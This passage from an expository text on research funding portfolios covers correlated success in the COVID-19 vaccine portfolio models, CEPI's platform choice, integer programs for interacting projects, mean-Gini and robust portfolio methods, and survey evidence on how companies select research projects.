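Ahuja and colleagues based the values on historical data and discussions with experts. They set the overall level at 0.9 and every subcategory at 0.8. Established platforms got 0.8, RNA got 0.6 because no approved human vaccine had used it, and DNA got 0.4. The last level was 0.5 for a candidate in phase 3, 0.32 in phase 2, 0.23 in phase 1 and 0.14 before human trials. Multiplying the four values gives a phase 3 candidate a 28.8% chance of success on an established platform and 21.6% on the RNA platform.

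The shared levels create the correlations. If two phase 3 candidates on established platforms belong to the same subcategory, they share everything except the last level, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5²) = 43%.

If two candidates share only a platform, each has its own 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of succeeding at the last two levels, and the chance that at least one candidate succeeds is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.6²) = 46%. If they use different platforms, that chance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.68²) = 48%.

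| The two candidates share | At least one succeeds | Both succeed | Second's chance if the first works | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcategory | 43% | 14% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Platform only | 46% | 12% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Neither | 48% | 9% | 32% | 0.04 |

The model uses nine guessed numbers to calculate success probabilities for all 142 candidates then in development and correlations for their 10,011 pairs. The correlations are mutually consistent because they are calculated from common factors. But the model treats any two phase 3 candidates in a subcategory as equally alike, regardless of what a specialist might know about them.

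In *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics*, Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) show the order in which a simple search would pick vaccine candidates, each time adding the one that most raises the chance of at least one success. The first two picks are an inactivated vaccine and an adenovirus vaccine. The third is an RNA vaccine, which adds 10.0 percentage points, while a second inactivated vaccine with a higher chance of success would have added 9.8. Twenty candidates bring the chance of at least one success to 87%. Adding more candidates cannot raise it above 90%, because of the 10% chance that no vaccine works.

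### Diversification without a variance penalty

The government in this model maximizes expected benefit minus cost, with no penalty for variance. It spreads its money across candidates because extra working capacity has diminishing value. If a country needs 12 months to vaccinate everyone, doubling its capacity saves six months and doubling it again saves only three. The earliest doses also do the most good, because they go to the people at greatest risk.

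Suppose one unit of working capacity is worth 100 and two units are worth 130. A government that puts two units into one phase 3 candidate has an expected benefit of 0.288 × 130, or 37. The expected benefit is 51 if it puts one unit into each of two candidates on different platforms, and 48 if the two candidates are in the same subcategory. If the second unit were worth another 100, all three choices would have an expected benefit of 58, and a risk-neutral government would have no reason to split the money.

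The benefit curve therefore replaces the mean-variance model's risk-aversion parameter λ. This is an improvement because analysts can estimate the curve from deaths and lost output, whereas nobody has measured society's λ. The estimates can still be wrong. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that treatments and other measures would have removed half of the harm before vaccines arrived, an assumption they later called too optimistic.

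For the United States, the best portfolio had 27 candidates and capacity for 462 million courses a month, of which about 98 million could be expected to work. It would have cost $170 per person and brought an expected benefit of $923. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, spent $18 billion on six candidates, while this portfolio would have cost $55.5 billion.

Spending half the optimal budget would have achieved about four fifths of the world's expected benefit, $109 per person out of $137. A government could therefore miss the optimal budget by a wide margin and still get most of the benefit.

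The best number of candidates to fund is less certain than the case for spending heavily. In the model, the capacity to make one course a year costs $10 whichever candidate it is for, and adding a candidate has no fixed cost. A portfolio can therefore include a small amount of capacity for a doubtful vaccine without the cost of a whole production line. The table gives the best portfolios under other assumptions.

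| Assumption | US candidates | US capacity (million courses a month) | Candidates, average country | World benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 inputs | 27 | 462 | 8.8 | $137 |
| RNA platform at 0.8 | 24 | 448 | 9.0 | $141 |
| Each candidate half as likely to fail at the last level | 25 | 337 | 12.8 | $162 |
| The same, with subcategories twice as likely to fail | 30 | 407 | 13.6 | $151 |
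| Capacity costs $4 | 30 | 790 | 13.9 | $162 |
| Capacity costs $20 | 18 | 304 | 5.7 | $113 |
| Capacity costs $40 | 12 | 187 | 3.4 | $86 |

Ahuja and colleagues thought the true cost was probably between $4 and $20. As the cost rises across that range, the best number of candidates for the United States falls from 30 to 18, so the guess about cost matters far more than the guess about RNA.

### The test with higher correlation

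The fourth row of the table was meant to show the effect of stronger correlation. Ahuja and colleagues doubled the chance of failure at the subcategory level and halved it at the candidate level, intending to leave each vaccine's overall chance of success unchanged. They found that the average country's portfolio grew from 8.8 candidates to 13.6 and concluded that higher correlation leads countries to diversify more.

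But the changes they describe also make success more likely. For a phase 1 candidate, the probability of success falls from 0.8 to 0.6 at the subcategory level and rises from 0.23 to 0.615 at the candidate level, so their product rises from 0.184 to 0.369. The product triples for a candidate not yet in human trials but rises only from 0.40 to 0.45 for one in phase 3. Early candidates therefore become much more attractive for a reason unrelated to correlation. The published results fit this explanation, since total capacity worldwide hardly changes but the amount expected to work rises by 18%.

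The third row of the table adds no subcategory risk and has 12.8 candidates, so most of the increase occurs without that added risk. This comparison still does not isolate the effect of correlation, because when fewer vaccines fail for individual reasons, shared problems make up more of the remaining risk.

A cleaner test would lower the subcategory level to 0.6 and raise the candidate level to 0.667 for phase 3 only, which keeps the chance of success for each vaccine on an established platform at 28.8%. Two candidates in the same subcategory would then have a 38% chance of at least one success, down from 43%, while two in different subcategories would still have a 46% chance. Stronger correlation clearly favors moving money to other subcategories. It is unclear whether it also favors funding more candidates in total, because each addition to a crowded subcategory is worth less.

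### A forecast from sixteen experts

In *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) used expert elicitation to forecast when a vaccine would arrive. They interviewed 16 specialists and ran 30,000 simulations that randomly determined whether a candidate passed each phase and how long the phase took. On average, the experts put the chance of passing phase 3 at 65% for protein vaccines, 50% for vaccines using a non-replicating viral vector, 47% for RNA vaccines and 43% for inactivated vaccines.

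To represent correlation, the simulation raised a candidate's chance of success after another on the same platform succeeded and lowered it after one failed. Many experts struggled to say how strong this link should be, and only one rated it for DNA vaccines. For RNA vaccines, four of seven experts called the link low, and the researchers used that rating. All five who rated non-replicating adenovirus vaccines called it high. Ahuja and colleagues were working in the same months, but their August inputs imply a stronger link for RNA than for adenovirus vaccines, with a correlation of 0.36 between two phase 3 RNA vaccines and 0.30 between two adenovirus ones.

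The simulations gave a 50% chance of an approved vaccine by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of that year. At least one of Operation Warp Speed's six candidates succeeded in 79% of runs. A low-risk set of six selected by the researchers had at least one success in 86%, but the first vaccine they selected came from the Chinese company Sinovac and would have been politically difficult for the US government to buy.

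That seven-point gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the experts' answers. When McDonnell and colleagues lowered every success probability by one standard deviation and lengthened the timelines by half, Operation Warp Speed's chance dropped to about 55%. The opposite changes raised it above 98%.

### Guesses and outcomes

In early August 2020, a World Health Organization official listed six candidates in phase 3, according to Manila Bulletin's *Six COVID-19 vaccine candidates, including 3 from China, now in phase-3 trials* (2020). Three were Chinese inactivated vaccines, one was the Oxford/AstraZeneca viral-vector vaccine, and two were RNA vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech. All six eventually won authorization in at least one country. The August inputs implied an average of 1.6 successes and a 0.3% chance that all six would succeed.

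Authorization is an easier test than the model's definition of success, which also required fast production at scale. In January 2021, Ahuja and colleagues noted that Pfizer, BioNTech's partner, had delivered only half of the 40 million doses it had planned for 2020. They still judged their probabilities modestly pessimistic, because they had expected several heavily funded vaccines to fail and by then only one definitely had. That was a University of Queensland vaccine, for which Australia had agreed to pay $1 billion. Its developers abandoned it because it caused false positives on HIV tests. By mid-2022, five of Operation Warp Speed's six candidates had authorization in the United States or the European Union.

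Ahuja and colleagues offer three possible explanations: good luck, estimated success probabilities that were too low, or estimated correlations that were too low. One pandemic doesn't provide enough data to distinguish between them. Six vaccines have a 26% chance of all succeeding if they are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, or if they always succeed or fail together and have a 26% chance of success. But the chance that the next six all fail is less than one in ten thousand if they are independent, and 74% if they succeed or fail together.

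The vaccines may also have shared a common factor that the four levels don't capture. Early in the pandemic, the Center for Global Development's *What Does Success Look Like for a COVID-19 Vaccine?* warned that the apparent front-runners might be too similar, with too many targeting the virus's spike protein. RNA, viral-vector and many protein vaccines could all target the spike, so spreading money across these platforms reduced risk less than the model implied. The spike turned out to be a good target, which may be one reason so many vaccines worked.

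The success of RNA vaccines is weak evidence that 0.6 was a bad guess, because an event with a 60% chance should happen more often than not. A probability of 0.9 would have made success only one and a half times as likely. Not every RNA vaccine did well, either. *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* reports that CureVac's was just 48.2% effective in phase 3, possibly because of new variants, and that the company did not apply for authorization.

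Some evidence also supports the higher probabilities that the model gave to older technologies. *Trends in COVID-19 Vaccine Development* found that two thirds of inactivated and live-attenuated candidates had reached late trials or approval, while 59% to 76% of viral-vector, RNA and DNA candidates were still in early trials. But a funder choosing among the leading candidates in August 2020 needed to assess two particular RNA vaccines, and a platform's average record was a poor guide to them.

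McDonnell and colleagues were most wrong about speed. They forecast less than a 2% chance of approval in 2020, counting conditional approval by a strict regulator but not emergency authorization. The European Union gave the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine a conditional marketing authorization on 21 December 2020. The experts had thought phase 3 would most likely take nine months and approval three more, but this vaccine took about five months in total. *COVID-19 Vaccines* counts nine vaccines as authorized by the end of 2020, though that count does not by itself contradict the forecast, which excluded emergency authorizations. The experts also underestimated efficacy, expecting the first vaccines to be 61% effective on average. *SARS-CoV-2*, a review of 40 candidates, found that most of those in phase 3 had an efficacy of 65% to 95%.

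In hindsight, the advice to buy more capacity holds up better than the advice to back 27 candidates. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that with the capacity they recommended for the vaccines that won approval, the United States would have finished vaccinating in March 2021 instead of July, a gain worth $167 billion. Most of the other candidates would have added little because the leading vaccines worked. The researchers say that diversification had not been critical by the time they wrote, but that nobody could have known this in advance.

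Athey and colleagues add that pessimistic forecasts or underestimated correlations would have made the recommended portfolios too large. The earlier test with better odds supports this for capacity, which falls by 27% for the United States, but the number of candidates barely changes, from 27 to 25. Because the model includes no fixed cost for each vaccine, it still spreads the money across many candidates even when most of them are likely to work.

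### An earlier choice among platforms

Two years before the pandemic, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a non-profit funder of vaccine research, faced a similar choice with even less information. It wanted platforms that could quickly produce a vaccine against an unknown disease. Applicants requested a total of $390 million for sixteen projects, and CEPI had about $140 million. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2021) describes the analysis that supported the decision.

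Reviewers estimated seven probabilities for each project, such as the chance that its vaccines would be safe and the chance that the platform would remain in use. Multiplying the seven gave the project's chance of success. The value of a portfolio was

Σ wₖ × P(at least one project on platform k succeeds),

where wₖ is the weight given to platform k. To set the weights, 48 experts and advisers chose between hypothetical portfolios. Their answers showed a strong diminishing value of success: raising RNA's chance from zero to 30% was worth 3.6 times as much as raising it from 30% to 60%.

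This preference had little effect. After meeting in person, the reviewers lowered their estimates so much that most platforms stayed in the range where the weights did not diminish. The best portfolio had two RNA, two viral-vector and two protein projects. Ranking projects by chance of success per dollar would have given almost the same list, with a third viral-vector project in place of one RNA project.

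Gouglas and Marsh also ran a mean-variance test. Portfolios with higher expected value tended to have higher variance, and the recommended portfolio had the highest expected value. However, the variance came from the spread of the reviewers' estimates and the experts' preferences, and excluded the risk that a project would fail. If every reviewer had given a project a 20% chance of success, that probability would have added no variance, even though the project would fail four times out of five. The test therefore measures uncertainty about the inputs, which is useful but differs from the risk in Markowitz's model.

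That doubt was large, because the recommended portfolio beat the runner-up only 54% of the time when the analysts drew the inputs at random from the estimated ranges. The choice of individual projects was more stable. Four of the six recommended projects appeared in over 80% of the 88 portfolios that came closest to the best one, while the other two appeared in 56% and 42%. The four more frequent projects resemble the robust choices in energy research.

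CEPI's board funded those four projects and, after further checks, rejected the other two, which were also the riskiest. Gouglas and Marsh could not tell whether the board had been too cautious, because nobody had asked its members how much expected value they would give up for less risk. One of the four was a protein platform called the molecular clamp, which the University of Queensland later used in the vaccine it had to abandon.

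## Projects that cannot be divided or that depend on each other

CEPI's board had to accept or reject each vaccine project whole, but the mean-variance model produces budget shares. In the two-programme example, a funder with λ = 0.02 gives 62% of the budget to one programme and 38% to the other. If each programme were a single clinical trial costing 60% of the budget, the 38% would be too little to fund the second trial.

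Rounding the shares to whole projects can miss the best plan. Suppose a funder has 10 to spend on three trials. One costs 6 and is worth 13, while the other two each cost 5 and are worth 10. If the funder could buy fractions, it would do best to fund all of the expensive trial and 80% of a cheaper one, for a total value of 21. Dropping the partly funded trial leaves only 13. Funding the two cheaper trials instead would give 20, even though the expensive one offers more value per unit of money.

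### The integer program

In integer programming, some choices have to be whole numbers. For each project i, let zᵢ be 1 if the funder pays for it and 0 if not. If vᵢ is the project's value, cᵢ its cost and B the budget, the funder picks the z's to

maximize Σ vᵢzᵢ + Σ sᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, with Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ B.

The second sum runs over pairs of projects, and its term sᵢⱼ counts only if the funder pays for both. sᵢⱼ is positive if the projects reinforce each other and negative if they partly duplicate each other. If project i is impossible without project j, the funder adds the constraint zᵢ ≤ zⱼ.

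Standard software works best without products such as zᵢzⱼ. *Modeling project interactions in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis* (Liesiö, Kee and Malo, 2024) describes the usual way to remove them. The analyst adds a dummy project that costs nothing, has the value sᵢⱼ, and enters the portfolio exactly when both real projects do. If y is 1 when the dummy is in the portfolio and 0 otherwise, the constraints 2y ≤ zᵢ + zⱼ and y ≥ zᵢ + zⱼ − 1 enforce this condition.

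### Four projects worked through

Suppose a funder is considering four projects against one disease.

| Project | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 3 | 10 |
| Diagnostic test | 4 | 11 |
| Vaccine | 5 | 14 |
| Freeze-dried form of the vaccine | 2 | 6 |

The drug and the vaccine partly duplicate each other, so having both subtracts 6. The test shows where to send the vaccine, so having both adds 3. Four projects make 16 possible portfolios, but the freeze-dried form requires the vaccine, which rules out four of them. The table lists the remaining portfolios that contain at least two projects.

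| Portfolio | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, test | 7 | 21 |
| Vaccine, freeze-dried form | 7 | 20 |
| Drug, vaccine | 8 | 18 |
| Test, vaccine | 9 | 28 |
| Drug, vaccine, freeze-dried form | 10 | 24 |
| Test, vaccine, freeze-dried form | 11 | 34 |
| Drug, test, vaccine | 12 | 32 |
| All four | 14 | 38 |

The funder should choose the drug and the test with a budget of 7, but the test and the vaccine with a budget of 9. The best choice includes the drug again only when the budget reaches 14. If the projects were unrelated and the funder could fund fractions of them, extra money would never reduce the amount going to any project. A funder who expects a budget of 7 to grow to 9 next year should therefore think carefully before starting work on the drug.

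Ranking the projects by value per unit of cost gives a poor result here. With a budget of 9, the funder would take the drug and the freeze-dried form, skip the vaccine because the remaining budget can't cover it, and add the test. The freeze-dried form is useless without the vaccine, so this portfolio is worth 21 instead of 28.

### Three kinds of dependence

Analysts often use the word "interaction" for several kinds of links between projects, which belong in different parts of the model. Only one of these, correlated success, is a covariance. Morton, Keisler and Salo (2016), in *Multicriteria Portfolio Decision Analysis for Project Selection*, distinguish shared costs from interacting benefits and treat correlated success separately, as a matter of portfolio risk.

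The table shows the difference for two projects, each of which costs 10 and has a 20% chance of producing a benefit of 100. The projects succeed or fail independently in every row except the last.

| Link between the projects | Total cost | Expected benefit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 57 |
| A shared laboratory saves 4 | 16 | 40 | 57 |
| A second success adds nothing | 20 | 36 | 48 |
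| A second success adds 200 instead of 100 | 20 | 44 | 70 |
| Both succeed 10% of the time instead of 4% | 20 | 40 | 66 |

Shared costs belong in the budget constraint, because the money saved can fund other work. Interacting benefits belong in the value terms sᵢⱼ, and they matter even to a risk-neutral funder. When benefits add up without interacting, correlated success changes only the spread of outcomes, so a risk-neutral funder can ignore the correlation.

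The last two kinds are easy to confuse because their terms in the equations have the same form. A funder who penalizes variance subtracts λ times the covariance whenever both projects are in the portfolio, and the term sᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ also applies only when both are included. An expert who says that two vaccines "overlap" might mean that one would make the other unnecessary, or that both would fail for the same reason. The analyst has to ask which one the expert means, because counting one link as both would penalize the pair twice.

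When the value of one project's success depends on whether another succeeds, correlation changes the expected benefit as well as the variance. Positive correlation lowers the expected benefit if a second success adds nothing, as with the two teams in Dasgupta and Maskin's model. But suppose two projects each have a 20% chance of success, the first success is worth 100, and a second adds 200. Raising the chance of joint success from 4% to 10% then raises the expected benefit from 44 to 50. Positive correlation is therefore good for projects that need each other, such as a vaccine and the device that delivers it, although the variance term always penalizes it.

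Liesiö, Kee and Malo show how to include this effect. The analyst defines possible states of the world, such as a theory of a disease being right or wrong, so that the projects are independent within each state. Suppose, as in the earlier elicitation example, that two projects rely on the same theory, so the chance that both succeed is 8% rather than the 4% implied by independence. A bonus of 100 for joint success then has an expected value of 8 instead of 4. The correction changes only the numbers in the integer program, not its size.

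### Solar energy experiments

In the late 1970s, the US Department of Energy funded experiments that put solar power systems into everyday use. In *Selecting a Portfolio of Solar Energy Projects Using Multiattribute Preference Theory*, Golabi, Kirkwood and Sicherman (1981) developed an integer program to help the department choose among proposals.

They rated the technical quality of each proposed experiment on several measures and combined the ratings into a single score. The model maximized the technical quality of the whole portfolio, calculated as the sum of the chosen projects' scores, subject to the budget and the department's programme requirements. For example, a requirement for at least four flat-panel experiments would mean that the z's of the flat-panel proposals must add up to 4 or more. The department used the procedure to make its selection, and variations of it supported four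 other solar procurements.

Rios describes a competition of this type in *The U.S. National Photovoltaics Program and Applications Experiments in the Intermediate Sector*, though the department may not have used the model for it. In 1978, the department invited designs for solar systems of 20 to 500 kilowatts and selected 29 teams, 12 using flat panels and 17 using devices that concentrate sunlight. After the design stage, it chose four flat-panel and five concentrator projects to build, at sites that included a shopping center and a high school. Paying for designs first let the department postpone the expensive choice of what to build until it knew more, an option that a one-time integer program leaves out.

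Adding up scores assumes that the tenth experiment of one type is worth as much as the first. A constraint that caps the number of similar projects can reduce the resulting error, but somebody has to choose the cap. According to *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty*, much of the department's in-depth analysis also historically assessed each research activity in isolation from the alternatives.

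Scoring models can also misjudge the value of not doing a project. Clemen and Smith (2009), in *On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis*, stress that the analyst has to set an appropriate baseline score for this option. Suppose half of a project's score depends on technical quality and half on avoiding pollution, both out of 100. A project that scores 70 for quality and 20 for avoiding pollution gets 45. Not doing it scores 0 for quality but 100 for avoiding pollution, which gives 50. The project makes things worse, but a model that gives zero to every rejected project would fund it if there were money left over.

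### The National Cancer Institute

The American Stop Smoking Intervention Study was a National Cancer Institute project to reduce smoking in several states over several years. About twice as many states applied as the institute could fund. Hall, Hershey and colleagues (1992), in *A Model for Making Project Funding Decisions at the National Cancer Institute*, built an integer program to help choose among the applicants.

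Scientific peer review remained the main criterion. The researchers identified secondary criteria through a modified Delphi process, in which experts typically answer questions over several rounds and see summaries of each other's answers. They then used a questionnaire to measure the importance of these criteria and combined some of them into a single preference score. The program selected the set of states with the highest total score within the budget.

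Hall and colleagues gave the institute many suitable lists of states, which they generated by varying the budget and the preference score. This is a sensible precaution when choices are all-or-nothing, because a small change in the budget can replace one project with another, as in the four-project example. The institute's actual funding decision was one of these lists.

The researchers report that this list had significant advantages over those the institute's experts had compiled by hand. Two of the four researchers worked at the institute, so they knew what it wanted, but they were also judging their own model. An optimizer should beat a manual search when both are trying to meet the same stated criteria. The comparison does not show whether those criteria identified the states where the money would reduce smoking most.

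### Mean-Gini analysis

Neither of these objectives included a penalty for variance. For funders who do want to count risk, Ringuest, Graves and Case (2004), in *Mean–Gini analysis in research and development portfolio selection*, replace variance with the Gini coefficient. In this method, the coefficient is half the average gap between two independent draws of a portfolio's return. The better-known Gini coefficient for income inequality also divides by the mean. For a project that pays B with probability p and nothing otherwise, two draws differ by B with probability 2p(1 − p), so

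Gini coefficient = Bp(1 − p).

Subtracting this from the expected return, pB, leaves Bp², which is the average of the worse of two draws, since the worse draw returns B only if both do.

Replacing variance with the Gini coefficient fixes a fault in the mean-variance rule, which can favor two teams that copy each other over two independent ones. With the Gini coefficient, the independent pair in that example scores 13 and the copying pair 4. More generally, if every risk-averse funder would prefer one portfolio to another, a relationship economists call stochastic dominance, the preferred portfolio's expected return is at least as high, both before and after subtracting the Gini coefficient.

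The Gini coefficient also penalizes projects that are unlikely to succeed less severely than the standard deviation does. If the chance of success falls from one in two to one in a hundred and the expected benefit stays the same, the standard deviation rises about tenfold, while the Gini coefficient only about doubles. If a project cannot lose money, its Gini coefficient never exceeds its expected return, so its score always stays positive, though very small if success is unlikely.

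Ringuest and colleagues tested the method on five artificial projects and then on 30 real candidates from an unnamed company, and found the portfolios that no other portfolio dominated. They emphasize that the method needs only two figures, the expected return and the Gini coefficient. But both are needed for each portfolio, and the Gini coefficient depends on how often the portfolio's projects succeed together, so the correlations between projects still have to be estimated. Luo (2012), in *Optimal diversification for R&D project portfolios*, offers a way to estimate correlations between research portfolios and calls their influence on diversification critical.

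### Ranges instead of exact scores

Another approach allows for uncertain scores. Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007), in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, developed Robust Portfolio Modeling, which lets experts give a range for each score and rank criteria without giving exact weights. For example, they can say that a point of scientific quality matters more than a point of commercial potential. The same researchers' *Robust Portfolio Modeling with Incomplete Cost Information and Project Interdependencies* (2008) extended the method to uncertain costs and to projects that depend on each other.

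The analyst discards every portfolio that another one dominates. This works like belief dominance in the energy studies, except that the comparison covers all values in the ranges. Each project's core index is the share of the remaining portfolios that include it. A core project appears in all of them, an exterior project in none, and a borderline project in some.

In the four-project example with a budget of 9, suppose the vaccine could be worth anything from 4 to 16, the test from 9 to 13, and the freeze-dried form from 3 to 9. Two portfolios remain: the drug with the test, and the vaccine with the test. The test is therefore a core project, and the freeze-dried form is an exterior one. The drug and the vaccine are borderline, each with a core index of 50%. The funder can commit to the test now and study only whether the vaccine is worth more than 7, the value above which it is a better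 choice than the drug. Narrowing the ranges for the test and the freeze-dried form would not change the decision.

The drug and the vaccine have the same core index, but this does not mean that each is equally likely to be the better choice. If the vaccine's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 16, the vaccine is better 75% of the time. The funder also needs a rule for choosing among the borderline projects. Planning for the worst case favors the drug, because the drug and the test are worth at least 19 together, compared with 16 for the vaccine and the test. Minimizing the largest possible regret favors the vaccine, because it could be at most 3 worse than the drug but up to 9 better.

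Liesiö (2008), in *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*, describes how a telecommunications company used the method to choose products. Staff rated each product's expected profit, market risk and technology risk by email, and the available marketing and support staff limited the number of products. Product line managers then used the core indexes as a guide to make the final choice at a workshop. Liesiö suggests that this left room for their judgment and let the model include their different opinions without requiring them to agree first.

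Wide score ranges can leave almost every project on the borderline. In *Adjustable robustness for multi-attribute project portfolio selection*, Fliedner and Liesiö (2016) think the original method may be too conservative for real decisions, so they limit how many scores can differ from their most likely values at once. This is reasonable if the errors are unrelated, because twenty independent guesses are unlikely to all be too high. It is riskier if one group of optimistic experts supplied all the scores.

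### Computing time and the number of judgments

With 30 projects there are more than a billion possible portfolios, and each additional project doubles the number. Liesiö put the practical limit for comparing all the portfolios at about 30 projects, a comparison that could take several hours in 2008. A computer a thousand times faster would raise the limit by only ten projects.

Finding the single best portfolio is much easier, because the software does not have to check every one. A common technique, branch and bound, calculates the most that any portfolio in a group could be worth if fractions of projects were allowed, and skips the group if a known portfolio is better. *Resource allocation to interrelated risky projects using a multiattribute utility function* develops an algorithm of this kind for indivisible projects with uncertain outcomes. Robust Portfolio Modeling is harder because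 it requires finding all the undominated portfolios. Morton and colleagues point out that the number of these can grow very rapidly when projects are indivisible, and that analysts often use search methods that find good portfolios without guaranteeing the best.

For most funders, estimating the interactions is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. Thirty projects have 435 pairs, before counting groups of three or more. Liesiö, Kee and Malo tested how much a funder loses by leaving interactions out. They generated sets of 30 artificial projects with 30 interactions and a budget that covered half the total cost. When the interactions varied widely in strength, a funder who ignored them got on average only half the best possible value and made the wrong decision on nearly 40% of the projects. The losses were much smaller when the interactions were weak. In some cases with severe duplication,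 ignoring the duplication led to a portfolio worse than funding nothing.

But a funder does not need to estimate every interaction. In the tests with pairs, including only the largest fifth of the interactions recovered most of the lost value. The largest interactions were known in the simulation, whereas a real funder would have to ask experts to name the strongest ones before estimating them. Morton and colleagues cite an argument for leaving interactions out of the model and discussing the few important ones separately. That could work when there are only a few strong interactions, but many weak ones can also change which projects are chosen.

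Liesiö, Kee and Malo also reanalyzed a real choice among ten research projects, where 32 of the 45 pairs reinforced each other. Staff, equipment, energy and money were all limited, and energy was the tightest limit, since no seven projects could fit within it. If the funder ignores the links between projects, the best choice is projects 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9. With the links, projects 5 and 10 replace 6 and 9, although 5 and 10 have the lowest individual scores. Project 4 has the highest score but is left out in both cases because it would take 35 of the 60 available staff.

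## How companies choose research projects in practice

Few companies use an optimizer of any kind to choose research projects. *Future Directions*, a handbook chapter on project selection, reports that managers continue to prefer simpler financial analyses and scoring methods to the quantitative models that academics develop.

*New product portfolio management* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 1999) reports the best-known evidence, a survey that asked 205 US companies how they chose new products to develop. *Project portfolio management for product innovation* (Killen, Hunt and Kleinschmidt, 2008) reports the answers of 60 Australian organizations to many of the same questions. The table combines the Australian results with the US figures from Cooper and Edgett's *Portfolio Management*. Most companies use more than one method.

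| Method | How it works | US companies using it | US companies using it as main method | Australian organizations using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Estimate each project's profit or return | 77% | 40% | 77% |
| Strategic budgets | Divide the money among broad areas, then rank projects within each | 65% | 27% | 56% |
| Bubble charts | Plot the projects, usually by risk and reward | 41% | 8% | 25% |
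| Scoring models | Rate each project on several criteria and add up the ratings | 38% | 18% | – |
| Checklists | Ask yes-or-no questions about each project | 18% | 3% | – |

The better financial methods calculate an expected return. One that Cooper and Edgett describe allows for the company's freedom to stop:

value = (income × chance of commercial success − launch cost) × chance of technical success − development cost.

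Suppose development costs 5 and has a 50% chance of producing a working product. Launching the product would cost another 10, and it would then have a 60% chance of earning 60. The project is worth (0.6 × 60 − 10) × 0.5 − 5, or 8. If the company had to commit to the launch at the start, the project would be worth only 3. Managers divide the value by the development cost, here 8/5, and fund the projects with the highest ratios until the money runs out. They value each project separately, so they don't account for correlations between projects.

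A bubble chart comes closer to the mean-variance model, because managers use it to weigh reward against the chance of failure. On one chemical business's chart, more than half of the spending went to safe projects with small rewards, and about a quarter went to projects with small rewards that would probably fail. But a bubble chart shows each project's risk separately, so managers would not see if two projects at opposite corners depended on the same theory.

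Strategic budgets spread research money across different kinds of work. At Honeywell-AlliedSignal, managers divided research funds among fundamental research, new products, and maintenance of existing products, and ranked projects only against others in the same group. This works like the minimum portfolio weights that investors use to limit the effect of estimation error, since an overoptimistic forecast in one group cannot reduce the money available to the other two.

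### Whether the methods made a difference

In the US survey, companies that relied mainly on financial methods had the worst portfolios, with less valuable projects and a poorer balance among them. Scoring models and strategic budgets were associated with better results, and the best performers used an average of 2.4 methods. Cooper and Edgett blame the poor results of financial methods on a lack of reliable financial data when companies have to choose projects, not on flaws in the methods themselves.

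The Australian results were similar. Organizations that used financial methods did not have more valuable projects than others, and they were less likely to say that their new products took them into new fields. Killen and colleagues also asked managers to rate their portfolios on six measures, such as balance and fit with strategy. In the top fifth of organizations by these ratings, 81% of launched products succeeded, compared with 40% in the bottom fifth. But the ratings did not correlate significantly with the share of revenue or profit that came from new products.

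These correlations do not show that any method caused success. Managers rated their own portfolios, and each organization used its own definition of a successful product, so a satisfied manager could have rated everything highly. Well-run companies may also be more likely to adopt several methods, while companies in trouble may turn to strict financial controls. The Australian sample was also small, with only about 15 organizations that used bubble charts and about 14 that did not use financial methods.

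The newest comparable survey, which the Product Development & Management Association carried out in 2021, covers 651 firms in 37 countries. Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Best practices in new product development and innovation*. They found that no single practice explained the best performance. The best firms spent more on every type of innovation and were more willing to take risks and pursue radical ideas.

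The definition of the best firms explains part of this result. It includes the share of sales that comes from new products, which will tend to be higher at firms that spend more on developing them. Firms also had to rate themselves in the top third of their industry, and 48% of the sample did so.

The association has run such surveys since 1990, when firms reported that 58% of their new products succeeded. In 2021 the figure was 60%. If better selection methods spread over that period, they did not visibly raise the success rate. This is only weak evidence against the methods, because firms may have taken on harder projects and the samples differ, with North American firms making up only 6% of the 2021 sample.

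### SmithKline Beecham

SmithKline Beecham, a drug company that later became part of GlaxoSmithKline, changed its selection process because it did not trust its own estimates. *How SmithKline-Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (Sharpe and Keelin, 1998) explains that most of the information about each project came from its champions, who were competing with one another for money. One manager, quoted on R&D Today, the website of a research management charity, suggested that dishonest people could manipulate the figures under the old process. In 1993 the company began experimenting with ways to remove politics from these decisions.

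The new process had three steps. First, each project team had to present four plans instead of one: continuing as planned, "buying up" to a larger or faster project, "buying down" to a smaller one, and closing the project while keeping as much as possible of what the team had learned. Next, consultants and colleagues from inside and outside the project helped assemble the same kinds of information for every project. Analysts used decision trees to calculate an upper and a lower value for each project, and a selection panel debated the values until everyone accepted them. Finally, an independent group within the company chose a portfolio and presented it to the panel.

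Two invented projects show why the four plans matter.

| Plan | Cost of A | Value of A | Cost of B | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Buy down | 5 | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Continue | 10 | 60 | 8 | 50 |
| Buy up | 15 | 65 | 13 | 90 |

For its budget of 18, the company can either continue both projects, for a total value of 110, or buy down A and buy up B, for a total value of 130. If each team had presented only its plan to continue, the panel would have had no reason to consider the second option. A's leader can correctly object that the cut loses 20, and the panel can reply that the same money gains 40 in B. *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, an HSTalks lecture on the case, makes the same point about a project leader whose budget is cut.

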